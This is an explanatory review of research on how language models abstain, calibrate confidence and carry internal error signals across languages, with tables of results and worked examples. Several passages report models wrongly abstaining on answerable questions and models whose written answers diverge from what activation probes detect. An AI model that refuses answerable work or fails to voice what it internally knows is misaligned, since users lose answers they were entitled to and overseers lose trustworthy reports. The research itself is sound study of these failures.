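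A decision made in English about whether to abstain should still hold in Telugu when evidence is missing. But if the model knows a fact only in English, it will decide to answer and then give a wrong answer in Telugu. To avoid this, the system would also have to produce the answer in English and translate it into Telugu.

One of the nine methods reuses an English decision. With GPT-4 on MMLU, it averaged about 0.62 in the low-resource languages, level with the best of the other existing methods. With Aya-13B, it scored only 0.39. Reuse can therefore be competitive even when decisions overlap poorly, although the alternatives were also weak with GPT-4.

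### How much of a gap comes from answer accuracy

Suppose a detector catches half of a model's wrong answers and withholds a tenth of its right ones, in every language. In English the model would get 80 of 100 questions right. The detector lets 72 of those through and stops 10 of the 20 wrong answers, so abstain accuracy is 0.82. In Telugu the model would get only 40 right. The detector lets 36 of those through and stops 30 of the 60 wrong answers, so abstain accuracy is 0.66.

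The detector is equally good in both languages, yet the gap is 16 points, which is larger than most of those in the table above. In general,

abstain accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*,

where *a* is the share of questions the model gets right, *f* the share of right answers withheld and *c* the share of wrong answers caught. With *f* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5 this becomes 0.5 + 0.4*a*, so every 10 points of answer accuracy are worth 4 points of abstain accuracy.

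The effect can also raise scores in low-resource languages. A very cautious detector that catches 95% of wrong answers and withholds 40% of right ones would score 0.67 in English and 0.81 in Telugu. A similar effect may explain why GPT-4's stated confidence did better in the low-resource languages.

Telugu speakers get less reliable answers whatever the cause of the gap. In the first example, 45% of the answers a Telugu speaker receives are wrong, compared with 12% for an English speaker. But the model's abstention already works as well in Telugu as in English, so the remedy is to teach it more in Telugu.

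Feng and colleagues found that answer accuracy and abstain accuracy did not consistently rise and fall together across languages. This would be expected if detectors also differ between languages, and their feedback method did behave differently. It tended to let wrong answers through in high-resource languages and to withhold right ones in low-resource languages. They consider the extra false abstentions desirable because models know less in low-resource languages. But withholding a right answer has no benefit in itself, so the extra caution helps only if it also catches more wrong answers.

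AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows a fairer comparison between languages because it doesn't depend on how often the model is right. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On a scale of 100, assigning confidence at random scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, measured both quantities. They asked four open models factual questions, such as the capital of a given county, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In each language they trained a probe on the model's activations to predict whether its answer was right. On the questions about capitals, the models' average accuracy was 77% in English and, in relative terms, 64% lower in Bengali. The probe's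 AUROC fell by only 6%, from 79 to about 74. This result is close to the Telugu example, where the detector is equally good in both languages.

The result is weaker for exam questions. On humanities questions, AUROC fell by 22% in Bengali, from 79 to about 62. An AUROC of 50 is chance, so the probe's margin over chance shrank by about 60%. The margin of the models' accuracy over guessing among four options shrank by about as much.

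These probes also had training data in the language they were tested on. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar probe on English alone, its AUROC for questions about capitals fell from 80 in English to about 52 in Urdu, which is close to chance. The Urdu score rose to 67 when they trained a probe on all five languages together and to 70 when they trained one only on Urdu, so there was a useful signal in Urdu that the English-trained probe missed.

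Current models still do worse outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents on multi-step tasks in English and ten other languages, counting a task as solved if one of three attempts succeeded. Outside English, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 8.8 points lower, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points lower, and Qwen-3.6-35B, a smaller open model, scored 18.4 points lower. In *XLGoBench* (2026), which uses algorithmic puzzles, Tamil and Telugu had the largest gaps of six languages, though models scored near 100% on easy puzzles in all six. Neither benchmark measures abstention. With the detector in the example, a nine-point gap in question answering would become a gap of under four points in abstain accuracy.

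### One cutoff for 51 languages

Many systems withhold an answer when the model's confidence falls below a fixed cutoff. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested how evenly such a cutoff works across languages. They used three commercial services that return a probability for each option of a fixed question: OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, Microsoft-Decision-1 and Perplexity Decider. Each service sorted the same 1,000 voice assistant requests, in 51 languages, into 59 types, such as setting an alarm. If the top option's probability reached 0.9, the system acted on it, and otherwise it passed the request to a person. The researchers trained no models, and sorting requests is easier to score than answering open questions.

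gpt-6-luna correctly classified a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.52 and 0.30 respectively. With a cutoff of 0.9, only the English speaker gets an automatic response. The table shows how common this was.

| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage in English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Coverage in Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
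| Coverage in Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| English lead on requests classified correctly in both languages (average of 50 languages) | 11.2 points | 11.7 points | 8.6 points |
| Highest selective risk in any language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |

All three services had lower coverage in each of the other 50 languages than in English. Selective risk stayed low in every language, so the main effect on speakers of other languages was that the services withheld more correct answers. For 32% of Swahili requests, gpt-6-luna's top option was correct but below the cutoff, compared with 22% of English requests.

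Lower answer accuracy explains only part of the gap between languages. Yao and colleagues recalculated coverage as if 75% of the answers were right in every language, which removes the effect of accuracy seen in the Telugu example. Coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than in the average language.

Translation doesn't explain the gap either, because the gap remains when the English version is the translation. In a separate test, native speakers of 16 African languages had written the requests and people had translated them into English. Among requests classified correctly in both versions, the English translations cleared the cutoff 25 to 33 points more often than the originals. Translating the instructions and option descriptions into the user's language didn't narrow the gap, and with gpt-6-luna the gap widened from 8.3 to 18.1 points.

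A gap of ten points is avoidable. A small, older classifier fine-tuned on this task in all 51 languages had a gap of only 1.8 points. However, it made more mistakes, with a selective risk of up to 13.9%, and it differs from the commercial services in too many ways to credit the training alone for the smaller gap.

### A cutoff for each language

Differences in the confidence scale don't fully explain the gap between languages, because the gap remains when each language has its own cutoff. Yao and colleagues used one half of the requests to choose a cutoff for each language at which 5% of the automatic answers were wrong, then applied it to the other half. English coverage exceeded the average of the other languages by 17 to 19 percentage points in all three services. For gpt-6-luna, coverage was 57.8% in English and averaged 40.5% in the other languages.

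This comparison again mixes differences in accuracy with differences in how well the model's confidence ranks its answers. A model that makes more mistakes in a language has to withhold more answers there to keep the error rate at 5%, even if its confidence ranks them equally well. English accuracy was 4 to 8 points above the average of the other languages, so some of English's lead was bound to remain.

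Separate cutoffs also need labelled examples in every language. Even with 500 examples per language, about half of the fitted cutoffs exceeded the 5% target on new requests, because a cutoff chosen to meet the target exactly will miss it about half the time. A stricter procedure picks a cutoff only when the data show with 90% confidence that it meets the target. With 300 labels, it found such a cutoff in 63% of cases for Microsoft-Decision-1, 55% for Perplexity Decider and 11% for gpt-6-luna. In the remaining cases, it sent every request to a person.

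A shared cutoff can also be too lenient. Vangala and Vangala (2026), in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, trained a simple classifier to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages used in Africa. They set the cutoff so that the true topic's probability reached it for 90% of labelled articles. The system keeps every topic that reaches the cutoff and labels an article on its own only if exactly one topic remains.

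With one cutoff for all languages, the true topic met the cutoff for 90% of articles overall but only 77.5% of Somali articles. The system sent 9.5% of Somali articles to a person and labeled the rest itself, and 79.5% of those labels were correct. A separate cutoff for Somali raised that accuracy to 94.4%, but the system then sent 42.9% of Somali articles to a person.

The failure was worse in languages without any training data. In Oromo, the system had to sort tweets into three kinds of sentiment. With the shared cutoff, it labeled 9.3% of them by itself, and only 33.8% of those labels were right, about what guessing would produce. A cutoff set for Oromo sent 96.8% of the tweets to a person, which is the right decision for a model that can't read the language.

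Vangala and Vangala consider 100 to 200 labels per language enough. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but Vangala and Vangala set a looser target. They allow wrong automatic labels on up to 10% of all articles, counting articles sent to a person in the total, and their guarantee holds only on average over possible samples.

The voice-assistant services withheld too many right answers outside English, while the news classifier let too many wrong ones through. The same service can make either error. When gpt-6-luna judged whether one sentence follows from another, its selective risk at the same cutoff of 0.9 reached 29% in Urdu. So a developer who applies an English cutoff to another language can't know in advance whether it will be too strict or too lenient.

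### Translating the input

Yao and colleagues also had gpt-5.4-mini, another OpenAI model, translate every request into English before classification. With the cutoff at 0.9, English's lead on requests classified correctly in both languages fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. gpt-6-luna's coverage rose from 36% to 58% in Swahili and from 27% to 57% in Javanese. With separate cutoffs and a 5% error target, English still led by 7 to 14 points.

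The requests were originally in English, so translating them back could simply have recovered the original wording. About 18% of the translations matched the originals, ignoring differences such as capitals and punctuation, but the gap also shrank when the researchers excluded those translations.

Results were much less favourable in the languages of Indonesia. *Does System One Transfer?* (Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial service of the same kind, on the sentiment and emotion of sentences in regional languages such as Javanese and Buginese. Replacing these sentences with the Indonesian originals never lowered accuracy, and raised it by 37.2 points for Buginese. Machine translation into Indonesian with a small open model lowered accuracy in 6 of 13 cases. It raised accuracy by 11.7 points for Buginese, which Jev handled so badly that even a poor translation helped.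 Translating first is therefore worthwhile only when the translator handles the language better than the model that receives the translation.

### Confidence that is right on average

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with confidence 0.8 are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups answers by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy in each group. A calibrated model's confidence may still not show which answers are wrong. For example, a model that is right half the time and reports 0.5 for every answer has an ECE of zero, but it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

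Jev's ECE was lower in the regional languages than in Indonesian by 0.036 on one sentiment test and by 0.020 on another, and did not differ clearly on the emotion test. Fadli and colleagues had predicted that Jev would be worse calibrated in the regional languages, but its confidence fell roughly in step with its accuracy. The AURC, which is higher when errors are among the confident answers, still rose on all three tests, by 0.058, 0.039 and 0.090. Fadli and colleagues conclude that Jev's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well in the regional languages, so a cutoff removes fewer errors for each answer withheld.

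That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. AURC also rises when a model makes more errors, even if its confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones just as well, and Jev made more errors in the regional languages. An AUROC for each language would separate the effect of more errors from that of worse ranking.

The same study reports some of the few figures on confidence in current frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate model tested. On a sample of the first sentiment test, the frontier models' verbally stated confidence gave an AURC of 0.021 to 0.033, compared with 0.066 for Jev's probabilities. Higher accuracy accounts for part of the difference, and the figures pool ten regional languages with Indonesian and English. Even so, the frontier models' stated confidence was much more informative than that of Aya-13B, which kept repeating 0.8.

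Mariya (2026), *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, shows the weakness of calibration as a measure more clearly. It tested two open models on medical exam questions. Jais, a model adapted to Arabic, got 30.8% of the Arabic questions right. Its raw confidence was far too high, with an ECE of 0.309. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by one constant, cut the ECE to 0.042 by moving almost all of Jais's confidence close to its average accuracy. But its AUROC was 58 on the 100-point scale, barely above guessing.

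The other model, Qwen2.5-7B, had an AUROC of 73 on English questions and 65 on Arabic ones. Its reported confidence was above 0.99 on 69% of the English questions, and it got about two thirds of those right. In Arabic, its reported confidence was above 0.99 on 55% of the questions, and it got about half of those right. With a cutoff of 0.99, the model would have lower coverage and higher selective risk in Arabic. But the two question sets are not translations of each other, and they differ in subjects, level and number of options. Mariya therefore does not attribute the difference to language, and the figures can't be used to measure a language gap.

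Similar calibration across languages can also hide the problem that Yao and colleagues found. gpt-6-luna's expected calibration error (ECE) in each of the other languages was within 1.8 points of its English value, but its coverage was as much as 32 points lower than in English.

### Passages that hold no answer

The cutoff studies concern a model's confidence in its own answers. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues, 2023) presents NoMIRACL, the widest multilingual test of how models handle missing evidence. Native speakers of 18 languages wrote questions and judged up to ten Wikipedia passages that a search system had found for each. The models had to report that an answer was present or reply "I don't know". The instructions were in English, but each question was in the same language as its passages. The tests of English training don't cover that case. The researchers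 prompted models from 2023 and 2024, so the absolute scores are out of date.

When no passage held an answer, GPT-4 reported one 35.5% of the time, and Llama-2, Orca-2 and Aya-101 did so more than 80% of the time. Mixtral had the lowest rate, 17.4%, but it missed the answer over 40% of the time when one was present.

Models made the fewest false reports in Swahili and Yoruba, two low-resource languages. Thakur and colleagues suspect that because these languages have small Wikipedias, the search system returns passages that are plainly off topic and easy to reject. Their results for Mistral-7B, an open model, suggest another reason. The table shows how often it replied "I don't know".

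| Language | No answer in the passages | Answer present | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82.8% | 28.0% | 54.8 |
| English | 57.2% | 8.0% | 49.2 |
| Swahili | 85.2% | 57.6% | 27.6 |
| Yoruba | 76.4% | 50.0% | 26.4 |
| Bengali | 36.8% | 20.4% | 16.4 |
| Telugu | 26.0% | 17.6% | 8.4 |

In Swahili, Mistral-7B replied "I don't know" to more than half of the questions it could have answered from the passages. Its low rate of false reports in Swahili comes partly from defaulting to that reply, which also made weak models look good on Thai passages. In Telugu, another low-resource language, it hardly distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions and made the opposite error, tending to report an answer whether or not the passages contained one.

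Thakur and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on NoMIRACL questions in all 18 languages. Llama-3-8B then missed fewer answers (34.7%, down from 45.3%) but more often reported an answer when there was none (44.7%, up from 26.8%). In Arabic it always reported an answer, and in Bengali it mostly replied "I don't know". Mistral-7B got worse on both measures. Training on a language therefore doesn't ensure that a model learns to abstain sensibly in it.

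Newer models show a similar imbalance. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems in English, French and Greek. With a hint prompt, Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen3 models flagged unsolvable problems about equally often in all three languages. But they wrongly abstained on solvable problems more often in French than in English, and most often in Greek, a gap that a test with only unsolvable problems would not have shown.

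The study also included two models, each adapted to one language. French-Alpaca-8B abstained most in French and Llama-Krikri-8B most in Greek, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. The extra training seems to have made each model more likely to abstain in that language without making it better at judging when it should.

The scoring method can itself create a measured gap between languages. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) found more unsupported content in answers in Danish, and especially Icelandic, than in English or German. A trained classifier flagged this content, and according to the paper, it may raise more false alarms in the lower-resource languages.

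## Whether the model knows but does not say so in another language

When a model accepts a false premise in Lao, its answer doesn't show whether it failed to detect the problem or detected it and went along anyway. A model that can't read Lao needs more Lao training data, while one that detects the problem but doesn't act on it may need only a better prompt or a monitor that reads its activations.

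In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes in one language and tested them in others to tell these failures apart. The internal signal carried over much better than the behaviour. A probe trained on English distinguished true premises from false ones in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, with 79% accuracy, but the model, Qwen2.5-7B, correctly handled only 8% of false-premise questions in Khmer. The researchers gave these models no abstention training, so the results describe the signal that such training would start from.

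### Training a probe in one language and testing it in another

A language model passes a question through a stack of layers, each of which turns every piece of text into a new list of numbers called an activation. Xiao and colleagues took the activation at the last piece of the question, after the model has read the whole question but before it begins to answer. For each layer and each language, they trained a linear classifier to sort questions into two kinds, such as those with true premises and those with false ones. They then tested every classifier on every language without retraining it. With eight languages, this gives 64 scores per layer.

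They built three datasets for this. FreshQAParallel contains pairs of questions that differ only in whether the premise is true. For example, annotators changed "Google" to "OpenAI" in "When did Google release ChatGPT?" GPT-4o translated the pairs from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Malay, Khmer and Lao, and linguists checked the results. SeaRefuse mixes answerable questions with questions about people, places and works that don't exist, in five languages. TrueFalseMultiLang contains true and false statements in eight languages, six of them European.

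The pairing in FreshQAParallel prevents a probe from scoring well just by recognising a topic. SeaRefuse gives weaker evidence. In most of its test set, GPT-4o wrote the questions about invented entities, while the answerable questions came from existing collections, so a probe could separate them partly by style. The probe accuracy of 93% to 97% on SeaRefuse may therefore overstate how well the model detects that an entity doesn't exist.

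In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred worst between languages at the third layer and best at the 19th. In Llama-3.1-8B, transfer peaked in the middle layers, and in both models it declined towards the final layers. This fits a common account in which the early layers process the words of a particular language, the middle layers represent content in a form largely shared across languages, and the last layers turn that content back into words. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) likewise used intermediate layers to narrow calibration gaps between languages without training.

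Even at the model's 19th layer, the English probe's accuracy fell from 89% on English questions to 79% on questions in Khmer, the hardest language. Guessing would score 50%, so the probe kept about three quarters of its margin over chance. In a comparison of ways to read the activations, probes that read the last token averaged 86.8% in the language they were trained on and 84.0% in the others.

Relative to their accuracy on their own language, probes trained on low-resource languages transferred better than probes trained on high-resource ones. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the features marking a false premise in Khmer also exist in English activations, whereas some of the English features are missing in Khmer. That is plausible, but part of the asymmetry arises because a Khmer probe scores lower on its own language and so has less accuracy to lose when applied to English.

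### Predicting wrong answers in another language

A model may know something in one language but not in another, whereas a false premise stays false when translated. To test probes on knowledge gaps, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained one to predict from a model's activations whether its answer to a French question was right. They then applied it to English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. The table gives AUROC (chance is 50) for Qwen3-8B's answers to MKQA, the multilingual question set that Park and colleagues also used.

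| Language tested | Probe trained on French | Probe trained on the language tested |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82 | 82 |
| Spanish | 82 | 83 |
| Russian | 80 | 79 |
| Polish | 73 | 82 |
| English | 70 | 78 |
| Japanese | 64 | 87 |

The results only partly support Kyriakou and colleagues' conclusion that the probe ranks answers less well the further a language is from French. Spanish and Japanese fit, but the probe did ten points better in Russian than in English, even though English shares its alphabet and much of its vocabulary with French. On the second dataset, which contains exam questions, the French probe scored between 72 and 75 in all five other languages, and it did no worse in Japanese than in English.

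A probe's failure in a new language also doesn't prove that the shared signal is missing, because in these tests the way the probe is built matters as much as the language. A simpler probe, which compares each activation with the average for right answers and the average for wrong ones, scored 83 on the same Japanese questions from MKQA, again without any Japanese training data. On the Japanese exam questions, however, it scored 52, which is close to chance.

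These results resemble those of Datta and colleagues, whose English-trained probe was almost useless in Urdu although an Urdu-trained probe worked. The model's activations carry information about its own errors in each language, but a probe trained on another language doesn't reliably find it. False premises seem to be an easier case. None of the languages in *Shared Doubt* is low-resource, so results could well be worse in Khmer or Lao. Safety refusals are a different behaviour, but they also transfer unevenly. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) found that the internal direction behind them works less reliably in some low-resource languages.

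A developer may not need a probe to rank answers. The average probability that Qwen3-8B assigned to the words of its answer ranked the Japanese MKQA answers with an AUROC of 81, far above the French probe's. But those probabilities were much too high, with an ECE of 0.56, so a developer couldn't treat them as the chance that an answer was right and would need to fit a cutoff.

### Lining up the languages

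If Khmer activations differ from English ones in a regular way, a simple correction could let an English probe read them. Xiao and colleagues tried two corrections that change neither the model nor the probe.

Mean shifting moves every Khmer activation by the same amount. Let *e* be the average activation of the English training questions and *k* the average activation of their Khmer translations. A new Khmer question with activation *x* becomes

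*x*′ = *x* + (*e* − *k*).

Linear projection can also rotate and stretch the activations. Put the activations of the English training questions in the rows of a matrix *E*, and those of the Khmer translations in the same order in the rows of *K*. The method of least squares finds the matrix *W* that minimises

‖*E* − *KW*‖²,

which is the sum of the squared differences between the English activations and the projected Khmer ones. A new Khmer question then becomes *x*′ = *xW*.

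Suppose an activation has only two numbers instead of thousands. In English, questions with true premises are at (2, 0) and questions with false premises are at (4, 0), so the probe flags any question whose first number exceeds 3. In Khmer, the same questions are at (5, 1) and (7, 1), so the English probe flags both. Mean shifting subtracts the difference between the Khmer mean, (6, 1), and the English mean, (3, 0), from each Khmer activation. This moves the Khmer questions to (2, 0) and (4, 0), where the probe classifies both correctly.

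Now suppose that Khmer activations mark a false premise in the second number, with true premises at (6, 0) and false ones at (6, 2). The Khmer mean is still (6, 1), but the shift moves the questions to (3, −1) and (3, 1). Their first numbers are identical, so the English probe can't separate them. It can if a projection that turns (*a*, *b*) into (*a*/3 + *b*, 0) is applied to the original activations instead, which moves the questions to (2, 0) and (4, 0).

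Averaged over the eight languages of FreshQAParallel, mean shifting closed much of the gap between a probe trained on another language and one trained on the language tested, and projection closed nearly all of it. Mean shifting helps most in early layers, where a developer wouldn't choose to put a probe. In a test with English, Thai and Chinese, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% at the fourth layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at the 18th. But it needs no translations. Averages taken from unrelated questions in each language gave accuracies of 72.0% and 86.6% at those two layers.

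With projection, the larger Qwen2.5-14B reached 88.2% in Khmer using a probe trained on Malay, and 86.6% in Lao using one trained on Thai. Xiao and colleagues report that these combinations beat the probes trained on Khmer and Lao. The comparison somewhat favours projection because its scores are the best from many combinations of layer and language, some of which will score well by luck.

The success of projection is also less surprising than it looks. The least-squares solution is *W* = *K*⁺*E*, where *K*⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of *K*, a generalisation of the ordinary matrix inverse. If the English probe has weights *v*, it gives a projected Khmer question the score

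*xWv* = *xK*⁺(*Ev*),

leaving out a constant. *Ev* is the list of scores that the English probe gives to the English training questions, and *K*⁺(*Ev*) is the least-squares rule for predicting those scores from the Khmer activations. So projection in effect trains a new Khmer probe and takes its labels from the English one. It will work whenever the Khmer activations contain a signal that a linear probe can read, even if that signal looks nothing like the English one.

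Projection is therefore good evidence that the signal exists in Khmer, but weak evidence that it has the same form as in English. The 79% that the English probe reached without correction is better evidence of a shared form. The algebra also limits the practical benefit, because Xiao and colleagues needed about 480 translated question pairs, and a developer who has translated 480 labelled questions into Khmer could train a Khmer probe on them instead. Projection would save effort if *W* came from ordinary translated text and were reused for any number of probes, as Xiao and colleagues propose for use at scale.

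They also found that probes trained on Khmer did better on questions in other languages than on Khmer questions, once the other languages' activations were projected into the Khmer space. They suggest that projection removes features specific to the other language. As evidence, they show that capturing 95% of the variation in English activations took 116 dimensions before projection and 87 afterwards. A simpler explanation is that the model understands the questions better in the other languages, so their activations carry a clearer signal.

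### Fine-tuning on translated questions

Xiao and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to translate questions between languages, such as from Khmer to English. Although the training data didn't indicate which questions were answerable, average probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B's best layer rose by 2.3%, to 88%. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on Khmer–Thai or Lao–English pairs raised accuracy in the upper layers by more than 10%. Translation training apparently made the representations of different languages more similar in the layers that shape the output's wording.

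The gains on SeaRefuse were much smaller. After Khmer–English training, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in Chinese and by less than half a point in English, Indonesian and Thai, and fell by a quarter of a point in Vietnamese. Xiao and colleagues call the improvement in Chinese, one of Qwen's two main languages, a self-defence mechanism. They suggest, without direct evidence, that unanswerable questions in a weak language activate safeguards tied to a strong one. Fine-tuning only on translations of answerable questions could test this, because a similar gain in Chinese would rule the explanation out.

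All these improvements are in probe accuracy. A model whose activations have become easier to read won't necessarily reject more false premises.

### What the models answer

Xiao and colleagues also put the false-premise questions to Qwen2.5 models, with and without a hint in the prompt that the premise might be false. The table gives the percentage of questions each model handled correctly.

| Language | 7 billion parameters | With hint | 72 billion parameters | With hint |
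|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30.6 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Vietnamese | 19.7 | 44.2 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| Malay | 19.0 | 37.4 | 55.8 | 73.5 |
| Thai | 19.7 | 32.7 | 55.1 | 67.3 |
| Khmer | 8.2 | 11.6 | 33.3 | 44.9 |
| Lao | 0.7 | 2.0 | 31.3 | 38.1 |

The smaller model fails almost completely in Lao. The percentages fit a set of 147 questions, which would mean that it handled one Lao question correctly without the hint and three with it. Yet its internal signal was still substantial. Every probe did worst on Khmer, so the English probe's accuracy on Lao should have been at least the 79% it reached on Khmer. These answers come from the instruction-tuned version, but Xiao and colleagues found the same probe patterns in base and instruction-tuned models.

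By default, a model tries to answer a question, but a hint that it may reject the premise can correct this. In Vietnamese, the hint more than doubled the small model's score, so the model must already have been able to recognise many of the false premises and reject them in words. In effect, the hint lowered the amount of internal evidence the model needed before objecting.

But a hint doesn't help the model understand the question or improve its Lao. If the hint was in Lao, the small model may have misread it. The model may also have been unable to write an objection that a scorer could recognise. Or the probe may detect something vaguer than knowledge of the error. Activations may reflect that "Google" and "release ChatGPT" fit together badly, which is enough for a probe to flag the question, while the model still can't work out in Lao that another company made ChatGPT.

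Using a larger model improved results in Lao far more than adding the hint did, so a better prompt is a poor substitute for a better model when a model handles a language badly. The larger model handled 31.3% of the Lao questions correctly without a hint, compared with 2.0% for the smaller model with a hint. The hint helped the larger model more in English than in Lao, which widened the gap between the two languages from 27 points to 34.

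Every question in this test had a false premise, so some of the gain in Vietnamese may come from the model objecting more readily to all questions, including those with true premises. Testing it on the matched true-premise questions in FreshQAParallel would have shown whether this was the case.

Xiao and colleagues propose getting around the problem with probes that check each question as it arrives, so that the model gets a hint only when a probe detects a false premise. This is sensible in principle because it relies on the signal rather than the model's tendency to object. But 79% accuracy on a set where half the premises are false is too low for ordinary use. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 Khmer questions have a false premise and the probe is right 79% of the time on both kinds of question. It will catch about 40 of the 50 but also flag about 200 sound questions. Whether those false alarms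 do harm depends on how often the hint leads a model to reject a true premise, which the test does not show.

### Mathematics problems in French and Greek

*More Capable, Less Faithful* also trained probes on the models' activations to predict whether a mathematics problem was solvable. The problems came from ReliableMath, an English benchmark, and were translated into French and Greek for the paper. A single probe trained on all the available languages together was never significantly worse than a probe trained on one language alone, and for several models it was better. This suggests that the signal is largely shared across languages, but it doesn't test zero-shot transfer, because the shared probe was trained on every language.

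The signal was strongest in English. AUROC was 2.8 to 3.8 points higher in English than in Greek for Gemma-4-31B and two Qwen3 models. The gap was largest, at 7.9 points, for Llama-Krikri-8B, the model adapted to Greek, so its greater tendency to abstain in Greek doesn't come from a stronger signal in that language.

The researchers then compared the probe's result for each problem with the conclusion in the model's written answer, which another language model identified. They call the rate of agreement "faithfulness". The table shows this rate for all problems, combining results with and without the hint, and for unsolvable problems with the hint.

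| Model | All problems, English | All problems, Greek | Unsolvable with hint, English | Unsolvable with hint, Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 61.2% | 62.6% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1% | 72.8% | 77.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 71.2% | 72.3% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.4% | 49.8% | 51.0% | 52.3% |

Across all problems, the Gemma and Qwen models followed the probe slightly more often in Greek than in English, while Llama-3.1-8B followed it more often in English. Only the differences for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B were statistically significant. The researchers conclude that models are less faithful to their internal beliefs in their strongest language.

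That conclusion is too strong, because agreement partly depends on how readily a model abstains. About 78% of the problems are unsolvable, and a good probe will label most of those unsolvable. A model that abstains more will therefore agree with the probe more often, even if it doesn't use its internal signal. With the hint, Gemma and the Qwen models wrongly abstained more often in Greek, so part of the higher agreement on unsolvable Greek problems may come from a greater tendency to abstain on any problem.

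General caution doesn't explain all of the results. Without the hint, both Qwen3 models flagged more of the unsolvable problems in Greek than in English and wrongly abstained less often, even though the signal was weaker in Greek. So the strength of the signal in a language doesn't by itself determine how well a model acts on it, at least when the model reads that language reasonably well.

The hint also worked differently in Greek than in Lao. On unsolvable problems, it raised Gemma's agreement from 27.1% to 76.2% in English and from 28.7% to 78.7% in Greek. A model like Gemma, which solves 61.3% of the solvable problems in English and 56.5% in Greek, can use the hint in both languages. The small Qwen2.5 model seems not to know enough Lao to use it.

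### Reasoning in English about a question in another language

If a model has a signal of its own uncertainty but doesn't use it when answering in another language, letting it reason in English before it replies might help. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions in 22 languages, comparing nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty after it had written out its reasoning. When the model reasoned in English about questions in low-resource languages, the estimates improved substantially, and the gap between low-resource and high-resource languages closed.

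Alfarano and colleagues take this to mean that models still largely understand questions in a low-resource language but become unreliable when they have to write in that language. The Lao results fit this account well. An English probe could apparently detect the signal in the small model's Lao activations, yet the model almost never acted on it.

Khmer fits this explanation less well. If the model understood Khmer questions as well as English ones, its activations should separate true from false premises equally well in both languages, but they didn't. The English probe lost ten points in Khmer, and even the Khmer probe did better on other languages' questions than on Khmer ones. The model's comprehension suffers in Khmer as well as its generation, though by much less than its answers alone would suggest.

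Better estimates from English reasoning also don't prove that the model understood the original question. A model that reasons in English often begins by restating the question in English, which gives it another chance to understand a word it misread. The improvement could therefore come from better comprehension, better generation or both. Reading a probe before the model starts to reason and again after it restates the question could separate these effects. If the signal is as clear before the restatement as after it, the problem is in generation.

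The type of question matters too. In a multiple-choice test, the model is uncertain about which option is right and doesn't have to write an objection in Lao. Xiao and colleagues' questions required the model to notice a false premise and reject it. Giving Qwen2.5-7B their Lao questions and telling it to reason in English would test the generation account directly. If it still scored near 2%, it would have to lack more than the ability to write Lao.

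Even so, reasoning in English is easy to try because it needs no new training data, and the user can still receive the reply in their own language. For measuring uncertainty afterwards, methods that use output probabilities worked best for smaller models, while larger models did better when they stated their own uncertainty.

### Hedging as a habit of the training text

To express uncertainty, a model also has to use the right words at the right time, and languages differ in when writers say "I don't know". In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied models trained only to predict text, and not to follow instructions or decline questions. They trained a model of 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese alone and compared it with four English GPT-2 models and three Japanese ones.

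The internal signal was perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text a lower probability. The Classical Chinese model's average perplexity was 2.4 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones, and 4.2 times as high when the prompt attached an invented deed to a real event, such as a poet who passes an imperial examination and then presents the art of flight. Of the eight models, all but the two smallest Japanese ones assigned real history a higher probability than invented history.

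High perplexity is weaker evidence of knowledge than a successful probe. It means the text is unlike what the model has seen, and an odd phrase can cause it as easily as a false claim. Calling it "internal knowledge", as this study does, therefore overstates the evidence.

None of the eight models hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. The largest English model completed a sentence about the population of Mars with a figure of 6.6 billion. The Classical Chinese model hedged in 8.3% of its responses to familiar questions but only 3.5% of those to unfamiliar ones. The English models hedged about 4% of the time on both. The Japanese models, trained partly on Wikipedia, hedged in at most 0.7% of responses.

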